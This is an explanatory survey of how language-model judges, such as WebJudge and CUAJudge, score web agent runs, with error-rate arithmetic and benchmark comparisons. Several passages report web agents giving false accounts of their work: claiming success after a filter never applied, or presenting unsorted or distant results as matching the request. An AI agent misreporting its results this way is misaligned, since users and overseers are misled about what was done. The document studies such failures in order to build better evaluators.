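# Checklist and rubric judges for web agent trajectories

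## What a judge sees and how it goes wrong

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser for a user. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "book a table" or "find a used car", and the model clicks, types and scrolls until it marks the task as done or reaches its step limit. Researchers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to read the record of the run and decide whether it succeeded or failed.

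The simplest judges read the task and the run and give one overall verdict. Checklist and rubric judges first break the instruction into explicit requirements and then check each one. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one task, often with points attached to each. Checking every requirement is meant to stop the judge from passing runs that meet most but not all of them. But a language model usually writes the list too, and errors in the list can cause new wrong verdicts. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, and the disagreement matters most when developers use the verdicts to train the agent.

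### The record of a run

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the record of one run, its trajectory, as

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

Each s is a screenshot and each a is an action, such as a click or a typed word. The agent sees s₀, does a₁, sees s₁, and so on for T steps. A short form may take a handful of steps, and a long workflow several hundred. In the evaluation code for Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, a small web agent, a trajectory on disk consists of one screenshot from before each action, a log of the actions and any errors, and a file with the agent's final answer to the user or a marker that it gave none.

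Some records include more than screenshots. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories, each labeled by experts. Its records also include the reasoning the agent wrote before each action and two text versions of every page. These are the Document Object Model, the tree of elements the browser draws the page from, and the accessibility tree, a simplified version of it. Both contain structure and hidden attributes that a screenshot doesn't show. But more material doesn't always help a judge. In the paper's tests, when a judge built on GPT-4o mini was given both the final screenshot and the accessibility tree, its acceptances were slightly less reliable than with the screenshot alone.

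These parts differ in the evidence they provide. A screenshot taken after an action shows what the page displayed, and the action log shows what the agent attempted. The reasoning and the final answer are the agent's own account, which may be false. In an example from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent Browser Use replied with a list of cars "near Kentwood" that were in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Murrieta, California.

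Partly because of such answers, Xue and colleagues withhold the final answer from their judge, WebJudge, which reads the action log and a selection of screenshots. The judge of WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark from 2024, reads the screenshots and the final answer but not the action log. Two judges can therefore disagree about a run because they have read different parts of it. Longer runs make this worse. Runs by OpenAI's agent Operator often exceed 100 screenshots, so a judge must either read a great many images or leave some out, and it may leave out the one that shows whether the run succeeded.

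Even a judge that reads the whole trajectory can lack the evidence to tell whether the task succeeded. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that a run can look successful on screen when an edit remains unsaved or an operation has failed without a visible warning.

### Why there is rarely an answer key

An answer key would be cheaper than a judge and easier to trust, but it goes out of date on a live website. The correct answer to "Which car is cheapest?" can change when a dealer sells a car or cuts a price. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Microsoft removed about 48 impossible tasks from WebVoyager and moved the dates of about 50 more, so that a hotel search in Bali for January 2024 became one for January 2026. Microsoft's own benchmark,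 WebTailBench, needed the same repair in May 2026 because many of its dates had expired the previous November.

A benchmark can avoid the problem by asking only questions whose answers never change, but that leaves out bookings and most shopping. It can also check whether the agent reached a particular URL or page element, but a site redesign breaks those checks.

Researchers can instead host frozen copies of websites and write a checking rule for each task. These rules can fail in another way, by rejecting correct answers. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of this kind, asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If an agent answers with a full sentence that correctly names Acadia National Park, the rule rejects the answer because it accepts only the park's name. Across the five benchmarks that Lù and colleagues examined, the official rules recognised only 55.9% of the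 runs that experts counted as successes.

Writing rules also takes expert time for every new task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a model judge because checking the resulting system state for each of its varied tasks is infeasible. Human reviewers could judge the trajectories, but they could hardly keep pace with training. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* (2026), a method for training web agents that work from screenshots, calls a judge about 43,200 times. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this costs roughly $545, or a little over a cent per call, which is less than an expert would charge to read a trajectory.

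### A run that nearly succeeds

In one run that Rosset and colleagues collected, the agent Fara-7B had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911, from 2019 or later, within 200 miles. It filtered for certified cars, set the year and the radius, and sorted the results by price from low to high. Then it picked a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the filtered results.

Each condition in the instruction is a requirement. This instruction has five: the model, the certification, the year, the distance and the lowest price. Judging by the filters, the run meets the first four but fails on price. A run that meets most requirements but fails at least one is a near miss. For the user, this run is still a failure because the goal was to find the cheapest car.

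The fifth requirement, that the car be the cheapest, is also the hardest to check. A judge can confirm the other four by looking at the chosen car, but for this one it has to compare the prices of all the cars in the list, which may be in a screenshot from several steps earlier. The action log looks correct up to the last selection.

If the judge accepts the Porsche run, the verdict is a false success, or false positive, a mistake that one human reviewer was at first inclined to make. If the agent had picked the cheapest car and the judge had still rejected the run, the verdict would be a false failure, or false negative. The judge might do this because it never looked at the sorted list, or because it required a dealer's telephone number that the user had not asked for. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of training web agents, found both kinds of error when it re-examined every run that Fara's own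 judge had marked as failed. In some of the wrongly rejected runs, the judge had overlooked screenshots that proved success. About 21% of the wrongful rejections came from faulty reasoning, which includes inventing requirements.

The Porsche run is typical of how capable agents fail. Operator was the strongest of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested in 2025, and wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of its errors. A judge has to catch near misses like these, but the judges of that period often passed them. Lù and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of a judge built on GPT-4o. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart. The judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal. In another task, the agent tried several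 times to apply a search filter and never succeeded, but declared success in its reasoning, and the judge repeated the claim.

In the filter case, the judge gave more weight to what the agent wrote than to what the page showed. *OSReward* (2026), which compares a wide range of judges with human labels on four platforms, finds that this is the general pattern. The most common error is accepting incomplete tasks, and verdicts depend more on the agent's text than on the screen. Hiding the agent's text would remove one source of false successes. It would help less in the Porsche run, where the judge would still have to detect a lower price in a list of cars.

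### Counting the errors

Suppose that an agent makes 100 runs, of which 30 truly succeed and 70 fail. A judge wrongly accepts 20% of the failed runs and wrongly rejects 30% of the successful ones. The counts are then:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Run failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, here 14 of 70, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects, here 9 of 30, or 30%. Recall is the share of successful runs that it accepts, here 21 of 30, or 70%, so recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded, here 21 of 35, or 60%.

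These rates are realistic. Rosset and colleagues tested WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini on 140 human-labeled runs and measured a false positive rate of 22% and a false negative rate of 33%.

Researchers sometimes confuse precision with the false positive rate, which is easy to do. In the table, 40% of the accepted runs are failures, even though the judge accepts only 20% of failures. Lù and colleagues tested twelve model judges, built on models available by early 2025, and found that none exceeded 70% precision. At least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were therefore failures, but this figure is not the share of all failures that the judge accepted. Rosset and colleagues later re-examined 30 runs from the same collection that human experts had labelled successful, and decided that 8 had failed. They report this as a false positive rate of about 0.27. By the definitions above, it is one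 minus the precision of the human labels, because they sampled only runs labelled successful.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same two error rates, a judge assessing a weaker agent that succeeds in 10 runs out of 100 accepts 7 good runs and 18 bad ones, so its precision falls to 28%. For an agent that succeeds in 60 runs out of 100, it accepts 42 good runs and 8 bad ones, and its precision rises to 84%. A precision figure from one benchmark therefore doesn't apply to an agent with a different success rate.

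A further measure compares the judge with human labels as if both were raters. In the table they agree on 21 + 56 = 77 runs of 100. This sounds better than it is, since a judge that rejected everything would agree on 70. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.77, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. The judge accepts 35% of runs and the human labels mark 30% as successes, so by chance both would accept 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 of the runs and both would reject 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455. That makes p_e = 0.56 and κ = 0.21 / 0.44, or about 0.48. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that rejects everything.

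Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. When two annotators independently labelled the outcomes of 103 runs for Rosset and colleagues, they agreed on 79.6%, a kappa of 0.57. The human labels used to evaluate judges are therefore uncertain, and a judge with a kappa near 0.6 on such data agrees with them about as well as a second person would.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false successes or mostly false failures, which for some uses is the first thing to know. On a benchmark, the errors distort a single reported score, and they partly cancel. The 14 false successes and 9 false failures in the table raise the agent's score from 30% to 35%. In reinforcement learning, each false success reinforces the mistake the judge missed, as *OS-Themis* (2026) warns, and the agent repeats it in later runs.

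### Four ways to judge

There are four main approaches to reducing these errors. Lù and colleagues show a model the task and the run and ask for one overall verdict, without a list of requirements. Xue and colleagues have the model first extract the key points of the task, then use that list to judge the run as a whole. Rosset and colleagues write a rubric before the judge sees the run, then score each criterion against the screenshots most relevant to it. Sun and colleagues let the judge go beyond the recording where it has access, and inspect the files, databases and current screen to check whether the requested change took place.

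## The case for one overall verdict

A single-verdict judge gets no list of requirements, so it has to infer what the task requires and which parts of the run matter. These judges differ mainly in how much of the run they read.

### Three designs

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a judge that reads the instruction, the agent's actions, the last screenshot and the agent's reply to the user. Later papers call it Autonomous Evaluation. The model reasons in writing and then answers "success" or "failure". Its prompt separates tasks that ask for information from tasks that ask the agent to reach a page or change something. For an information task, the reply must contain what the user wanted. For the others, the judge should ignore the reply and look at the actions and the final page.

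In *WebVoyager* (2024), He, Yao and colleagues gave their judge the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them, but no action log. Under the judge's prompt, a task with two parts fails if the agent leaves one out. The prompt also instructs the judge to trust the screenshots if they contradict the answer, but to believe the answer if it contains something that no screenshot shows. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still follows this design as the standard protocol, giving GPT-4o the last 15 screenshots and the final answer.

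The simplified judge that Lù and colleagues built for AgentRewardBench also receives the agent's reasoning at each step, along with the page's URL and the action. It is also given either the last screenshot or the last accessibility tree. In one completion, it judges whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

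The 2024 papers differ on whether earlier screenshots help the judge. In He and colleagues' WebVoyager tests on 300 tasks, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 75.3% of runs when it was given one screenshot and on 85.3% when it was given all of them. Pan and colleagues found no gain from earlier screenshots in preliminary experiments, and suspected that the models of the time handled long inputs poorly. Another possible reason is that their judge already had the action log, while the WebVoyager judge has to work out what the agent did from the screenshots.

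### Arguments for asking only once

One argument for a single overall verdict is that it can cost less. Autonomous Evaluation calls a model once per run. WebJudge makes one call for each screenshot, plus one to extract the key points and one for the verdict, so a run with 100 screenshots takes 102 calls. But a single call can still be expensive, particularly if it contains 100 images. *OSReward* tested 27 vision-language models as judges and found that the reliable ones were expensive.

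A single-verdict judge also avoids the errors that a flawed rubric causes. Rosset and colleagues, who favor rubrics, concede that later steps can't easily correct these errors. Some evidence suggests that other intermediate steps can also make a judge worse. NNetNav, an older judge that Lù and colleagues tested, first has a model summarize how the page changed at each step, then rates the run from the summaries. With Llama 3.3, it reached 52.5% precision, compared with 67.7% for the simplified judge on the same model. This is only indirect evidence against rubrics, because NNetNav summarizes page changes rather than listing requirements.

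In one version of the judge built by Pan and colleagues, a model describes the last screenshot in words and a second model judges from the description. They hid the user's instruction from the first model because, when it knew the task, it more often described relevant features that weren't on the page. A judge that looks for each item on a list could make the same mistake. Still, with GPT-4 reading the descriptions, this version was slightly more accurate on web tasks than GPT-4V looking at the screenshot directly.

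Users also leave some requirements unstated because they are obvious. If someone asks for the most-searched items in a shop, the agent has to sort the items by number of searches, and the Autonomous Evaluation prompt tells the judge to expect this. A model that extracts only the stated requirements could miss such a step, as well as harm that nobody thought to forbid, such as an agent adding a warranty to an order.

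The simplified judge considers the whole task and checks for such side effects directly, but it judges them poorly. With GPT-4o and the accessibility tree, it caught 91.7% of the runs that experts had marked for side effects, but only 7.7% of the runs it flagged had any.

The last argument is that the judge improves whenever its backbone model does, with no redesign. Pan and colleagues expected this, and early results supported it. He and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.70 with GPT-4V and 0.72 with the newer GPT-4o, though only 0.60 with Claude 3 Opus. When Xue and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini, the WebVoyager judge's agreement with humans rose from 73.9% to 78.7%, but Autonomous Evaluation's rose only from 79.4% to 79.5%. This may be because Autonomous Evaluation sees only the last screenshot, and better reasoning can't make up for missing screenshots. Rosset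 and colleagues later tried GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge and found only a modest overall gain.

### Using an imperfect verdict

A judge that makes mistakes can still help an agent. Pan and colleagues let a GPT-4 agent retry any task that the judge marked as failed, up to three times, and its success rate on WebArena rose by up to 29% in relative terms. In this setting, false failures did more damage than false successes, which only lost the agent a chance to retry. A false failure made the agent redo a task it had already completed, and it nearly always failed the second time.

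In training, false successes are the greater danger. But a judge with only two possible verdicts has only two error rates, and a developer can measure both and correct for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this with a small model that reads only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated its false positive rate f and false negative rate m on separate labeled runs, and replaced each verdict v (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with the reward

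r = (v − f) / (1 − f − m)

If a judge has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.6 for an accepted run and (0 − 0.2) / 0.5 = −0.4 for a rejected run. A failed run then gets 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 on average, and a successful run gets 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, the same average rewards a perfect judge would give. On benchmarks for three desktop operating systems, training with the corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points, compared with about 7.5 for training with the raw verdicts.

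However, the correction works only on average, because the formula treats all failed runs alike. Suppose the same judge accepts 60% of near misses and very few obvious failures. A near miss then earns 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8, almost as much as a success.

### Testing the judges against experts

AgentRewardBench was the first benchmark built to test judges of web agents. Lù and colleagues took its 351 tasks from WebArena and four other existing benchmarks. VisualWebArena resembles WebArena, but its tasks require the agent to understand pictures. AssistantBench tasks use the live web. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows.

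The 1,302 trajectories come from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The Llama 3.3 agent did not attempt VisualWebArena because the model can't read images. Six experts who research web agents labeled the trajectories for success, side effects and repetition. A second annotator relabeled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

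Nine of the twelve judges were versions of the simplified judge, two were versions of Autonomous Evaluation rebuilt on GPT-4o, and one was NNetNav. The table compares some of these judges with the benchmarks' own checking rules.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
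| Autonomous Evaluation, GPT-4o, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The simplified judge on GPT-4o had the highest precision of the twelve judges, but its precision varied with the tasks. It was 94.6% on WorkArena's basic tasks and 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. WebJudge, which lists key points first, later reached 82.0% precision on the same collection with o4-mini.

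The rules are more precise, but they miss so many successful runs that the agents look much worse than they are. These are the overall success rates according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the rules:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

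The rules put GPT-4o's success rate at roughly half the experts' figure and rank it below Qwen2.5-VL. The judge overestimates success rates, especially Qwen2.5-VL's, but ranks the four agents in the same order as the experts do. The judge was therefore the better guide here for someone who only wants to know which agent is better. On WebArena alone, however, the judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, and the experts disagreed.

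### The early agreement figures

The 2024 papers reported better results than this for single-verdict judges. He et al. reported a kappa of 0.70 between their judge and human reviewers, the same as among the reviewers themselves. Pan et al. reported accuracies of up to 82.1% on WebArena and 92.9% on Android tasks.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. On WebArena, Pan and colleagues compared their judge with the official rules. The agent succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the rules about 85% of the time. In some of the judge's apparent errors, the rules may have wrongly rejected a good run. The WebVoyager figure comes from a single agent limited to 15 steps, so even "all screenshots" meant fairly few.

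Agreement was much lower in later tests. Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o on two sets of human-labeled runs by Fara-7B and got a kappa of 0.31 on one and 0.13 on the other. The agent, tasks and annotators were different from those in the earlier test, so the judge may not explain the whole drop.

### What a list would fix

Critics of these judges point to two weaknesses. The first is that the judges accept what the agent tells them. Xue and colleagues identify false final answers as a main reason the WebVoyager judge accepts failed runs. In one of their examples, a user asked for the most recent health and safety jobs. Browser Use never sorted the results by date but presented a job as the most recent. The rule about believing unconfirmed answers makes such claims easy to accept. On Browser Use's runs, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers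 71.3% of the time. Only 30% of those runs had succeeded, so rejecting every run would have done almost as well.

The simplified judge has a similar problem with the agent's reasoning. Lù and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini with only the URLs, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and no view of the page. Its precision was 60.7%, only 3.8 points lower than when it was also given the last screenshot (64.5%).

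A list of requirements wouldn't fix this on its own. An item such as "the job is the most recent" might prompt the judge to look for a sorted page, but a judge that accepts the agent's claims could tick it without checking. Hiding the agent's text or requiring visible proof would help more, and a single-verdict judge can do either. Sumyk and Kosovan's judge, for example, never sees the agent's reasoning. Hiding the final answer, though, would prevent the judge from checking whether the agent reported the right price when the user asked for one.

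The other weakness is that judges get too few screenshots or too many. Autonomous Evaluation with GPT-4o agreed with humans on about 85% of runs by the agents SeeAct and Agent-E, but on only 71.7% of Operator's, which are often much longer. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing intermediate screenshots. It may also be partly because Operator captures only the visible portion of the page, while SeeAct and Agent-E capture the full page. The WebVoyager judge gets the intermediate screenshots, but there can be too many for it to handle. Among Operator's runs, both judges agreed with humans less often as the number of steps grew.

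A list can help to choose which screenshots to keep, though it can't restore one that the judge never receives. In the Porsche run, the requirement "cheapest" is a reason to keep the page of sorted prices. Choosing may matter less as models improve. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sends whole runs to a judge in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes of data. This worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The judge marks progress on subgoals at each step, so the result shows that a model can take in a whole run at once but doesn't show that a single verdict on it would be accurate.

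A list should help most with a different kind of error, in which the judge has the evidence but overlooks part of the task. When Pan and colleagues examined wrong verdicts by their GPT-4V judge, they traced about half to faulty reasoning and only 5% to misreading the screenshot. In the cereal example, a separate item such as "buy the cereal" would have made the missing purchase harder to overlook. But about 30% of the wrong verdicts came from ambiguous tasks or success criteria. In those cases, whoever writes the list has to choose one interpretation before checking the run, and may choose the wrong one.

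## The case for listing key points before judging

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to address two weaknesses of single-verdict judges. It lists key points to keep the judge from overlooking part of the task, and it selects screenshots to make a long run short enough to read. They tested it on their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

### A benchmark of live websites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In one task, the agent must find boys' infant pajamas under $40. In another, it must find the top-rated hotel in Manhattan for four guests and the fastest public transportation from there to LaGuardia airport. Of the tasks, 167 come from Mind2Web, 24 are revised versions of Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from the related collection Mind2Web-Live, and 75 are new. There are 83 easy tasks (a human needs at most 5 steps), 143 medium tasks (6 to 10 steps) and 74 hard tasks (11 or more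 steps).

Each agent starts on a given website and may not use Google Search, which would let it skip much of the navigation. To see how much this matters, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

Online-Mind2Web also suits a judge that works from a list of key points. Many of its tasks state their conditions explicitly, and Xue and colleagues removed or rewrote ambiguous ones. The benchmark therefore avoids much of the ambiguity that caused errors in Pan and colleagues' judge. A list can't resolve that ambiguity, so results on Online-Mind2Web show how well key points work when the instruction is clear.

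### From task to verdict in three stages

WebJudge takes a task description T, the agent's actions A and the screenshots I, and returns an outcome O, which is either success or failure:

O = Evaluator(T, A, I)

In the first step, key point identification, a model reads only the task description and writes a numbered list of the conditions the agent has to meet. For a restaurant search, these might be a location and a minimum rating. Because the model hasn't seen the run, it can't adjust the list to fit what the agent did.

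WebJudge then selects which screenshots to keep. It sends each one to the model in a separate call, along with the task and the key points. The model describes the page, explains whether it contains necessary steps or evidence, and scores it from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot that scores 3 or higher. The score is for the task as a whole, so a page that matters for only one requirement could score below 3 and be dropped.

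WebJudge decides the outcome in a final call, which gives the model the task, the key points, the action log, the selected screenshots and the reasons for selecting them. The model writes its reasoning and then one word, "success" or "failure". The prompt includes an instruction to double-check each key point but doesn't require a separate verdict on each. Although WebJudge has a list of requirements, it still makes the decision in a single call, and the model can skip a requirement or give it too little weight.

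The model that describes each page is given the task, so it may report features that aren't there. Pan and colleagues hid the instruction from their describing model because of this risk. WebJudge reduces the risk by also passing the selected images to the final call, where the model can check the descriptions against them.

Xue and colleagues withhold final answers from WebJudge because the answers can contain false claims and because some agents, such as SeeAct, don't produce one. But for some tasks the answer is what the user wants. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, the agent had to list neighborhood maps of Brooklyn. It reached the right page of the transit authority's website and extracted the names, but never gave them to the user. WebJudge would see that the agent reached the right page, but without the final answer it couldn't check whether the user received the names.

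### Strict rules in the prompts

WebJudge's prompts add several rules that make it stricter than a plain request to check the list. The key-point prompt tells the model not to "infer or add any unstated elements", which should prevent invented requirements such as the dealer's telephone number in the Porsche example.

However, the same prompt adds its own requirement that the agent use the website's sort function for words such as "cheapest", "latest" and "closest". A user who asks for the cheapest car cares about the price and probably not about how the agent found it, but the key point will require the agent to sort or filter by price.

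The prompt for the final verdict repeats this rule and adds others about filters:

- The filter must have a visible effect on the results. If the agent selects a filter but never confirms it, the run fails.
- A filter range must match the request exactly. If the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for under $25, the run fails. It also fails if the user wants exactly two beds and the agent selects "2+".
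- Typing all the conditions into a search box isn't enough where the site offers filters, because the search may return items that don't meet them.

There are two exceptions. The agent doesn't have to filter if the page already shows every available item and the agent picks one that meets the requirements. The run can also succeed if a search correctly finds nothing.

The rules make sense on a live website, where the judge can't inspect the whole inventory. It can see whether the agent sorted the list, and a sorted list is good evidence that the first item is the cheapest. But a judge following these rules checks the agent's method instead of the result, so it can reject an agent that found the right item another way.

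The prompt's examples of failure also match errors that agents made on the benchmark. In one task, the user wanted used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, and Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012. The prompt lists the same two ranges as an example of a failure. Xue and colleagues may therefore have adapted the prompt to some of the runs they later tested it on, which would make its agreement with humans look better than it would be on new tasks.

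### The Porsche run under WebJudge

Rosset and colleagues don't report WebJudge's verdict on the Porsche run. Based on WebJudge's prompts, the key points would probably be a Porsche 911, certified pre-owned status, a model year of 2019 or later, a distance of at most 200 miles, and results sorted by lowest price. The screenshots of the filters and the sorted list should score at least 3, because the selection prompt gives applied filters as an example of useful evidence.

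The agent made its mistake only after filtering and sorting, so the final call would receive a list of key points that the agent appears to have met. The sort rule is meant to make "cheapest" easier to check, but in this run it could direct the judge to the one part of the search the agent did correctly.

The judge could still detect the mistake if it could identify the car the agent chose, since it is prompted to check whether the agent met all requirements and the filtered results showed a cheaper car. The action log and screenshots would show the choice if the agent opened that car's page, but if the agent only named the car in its final answer, WebJudge couldn't detect that the choice was wrong.

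### Agreement with human annotators

To test WebJudge, Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the benchmark. At least two annotators labeled each run, and a third settled any disagreement. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs on average, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge using the same model. Its estimates of the agents' success rates differed from the human figures by an average of 3.8 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, the difference with GPT-4o was between 6 and 10 points.

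The annotators based their labels on the task, the actions and the screenshots, the same material WebJudge reads. The agreement figure therefore can't reveal mistakes that come from ignoring the final answer. It may also understate the WebVoyager judge's accuracy. If that judge correctly rejects a run because the agent reported the wrong price, the rejection can count as an error when the annotators considered only the pages the agent reached.

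AgentRewardBench is a more independent test, because Lù and colleagues collected its runs and labels separately. For this test, Xue and colleagues used a more general prompt without the examples of wrong filter ranges. The prompt keeps the sort rule but drops both exceptions, and it tells the judge to fail runs in which the agent repeats actions without making progress. They also added the agent's reasoning to the action log, so the test doesn't show how WebJudge performs without it.

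A cheaper version uses WebJudge-7B, a small model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to select the screenshots. WebJudge-7B was trained on the descriptions and scores that four larger models gave to screenshots from three of the agents. A large model still extracts the key points and gives the verdict, so each run needs only two calls to it, however long the run is. In the AgentRewardBench test, that large model was GPT-4o.

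| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| WebJudge-7B, GPT-4o | 75.7% | 58.0% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% |
| Autonomous Evaluation, GPT-4o, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison with a single-verdict judge, because both judges use GPT-4o. WebJudge's precision is about 6 points higher and its recall is almost the same, so it accepts fewer failed runs without rejecting noticeably more successful ones.

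WebJudge has higher precision with o4-mini (82.0%) than with GPT-4o, but its recall is much lower. For every 100 successful runs, WebJudge with GPT-4o accepts 71, along with about 25 failed runs. With o4-mini, it accepts 48, along with about 10 failed runs. Switching to o4-mini therefore removes about 15 false successes but adds 23 false failures. On the office workflows of WorkArena++, WebJudge with o4-mini accepts only 17.3% of the successful runs.

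Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the o4-mini version is often too strict, but suggest that its high precision could make it a good source of rewards for training. The general prompt may contribute to the low recall, since it no longer excuses an agent from filtering when all items are already on the page. But it can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o, with the same prompt, accepted far more of the successful runs.

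### Do the key points make the difference?

WebJudge differs from the older judges in at least three ways: it lists key points, selects screenshots and applies strict rules about sorting and filtering. Xue and colleagues don't report a test that removes only the key points. They attribute WebJudge's strong results on long runs to the screenshot selection.

The results for individual agents support the same conclusion. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human annotators in the earlier version of the paper, which covered five agents and used GPT-4o for all the judges.

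| Agent | Autonomous Evaluation | WebVoyager judge | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 84.7% | – | 86.7% |
| Agent-E | 85.0% | 75.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 83.7% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 76.0% | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| Operator | 71.7% | 76.7% | 81.8% |

WebJudge is better than Autonomous Evaluation by only 1 or 2 points on SeeAct and Agent-E, but by 10 points on Operator, whose longer runs make it a greater handicap that Autonomous Evaluation sees only the last screenshot. If the key points were responsible for most of the improvement, the gain would probably be larger on the other agents too. However, the gain there may be small because SeeAct and Agent-E succeeded on only about 30% of tasks. If many of their failures were obvious, there were few near misses for a list of key points to catch.

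In the AgentRewardBench test, WebJudge-7B differs from WebJudge with GPT-4o only in the model that selects the screenshots. That change lowered recall from 71.2% to 58.0% and raised precision by 2 points, so the choice of screenshots can change many verdicts even when the method of listing key points stays the same.

The key points may still help the model choose better screenshots, since they are part of the selection prompt. A proper test would compare verdicts with and without the list on the same screenshots, then repeat the screenshot selection without it. The evidence from WebJudge supports the combination of a list, selected screenshots and strict rules, but it can't show how much the list adds.

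### CUAJudge asks for evidence on each point

WebJudge's final call can give a verdict without showing how it checked each requirement. Xue, Liao and colleagues tried to fix this with CUAJudge, a version of WebJudge for desktop software (*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). They built it to provide rewards for training agents on programs such as LibreOffice and the email client Thunderbird.

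CUAJudge keeps WebJudge's three stages but changes the outcome judgment. The model must label each key point as met or unmet and cite the screenshots or actions that prove it. If any key point is unmet, the run fails. The model must also compare the screens at the start and end of the run and decide whether the changes match the task. Any unrelated change to the document or software is a failure.

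The judge still does all this in one call and returns one overall verdict. It also keeps the rule about sorting for words such as "cheapest". Xue, Liao and colleagues call the second addition state difference analysis, but the judge is prompted to compare screenshots. It doesn't open files or query a database, so an unsaved document that looks right could still pass.

They compared CUAJudge with WebJudge on 1,444 runs from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with a checking rule for each task. CUAJudge agreed with the rules on 87.5% of runs and WebJudge on 85.6%. They also tested CUAJudge without the comparison of the first and last screens, and its agreement fell to 86.0%. Each cell in this table gives precision, then recall:

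| Agent that produced the runs | WebJudge | CUAJudge without screen comparison | Full CUAJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% / 82.7% | 70.5% / 76.1% | 74.8% / 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 76.1% | 82.1% / 84.8% |
| o3 | 38.6% / 53.1% | 44.4% / 48.5% | 42.1% / 50.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 59.0% / 71.0% | 72.1% / 68.1% | 66.2% / 71.0% |

Xue, Liao and colleagues write that requiring evidence for each key point substantially improves precision, but they don't test that change separately. The middle column gives a rough idea of its effect, because the version shown there still requires evidence but lacks the screen comparison. Compared with WebJudge, it has higher precision for three of the four agents and lower recall for all four. This is consistent with the model rejecting a key point whenever it can't find proof. Other changes to the prompt, such as the rule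 against unrelated edits, may also explain part of the difference.

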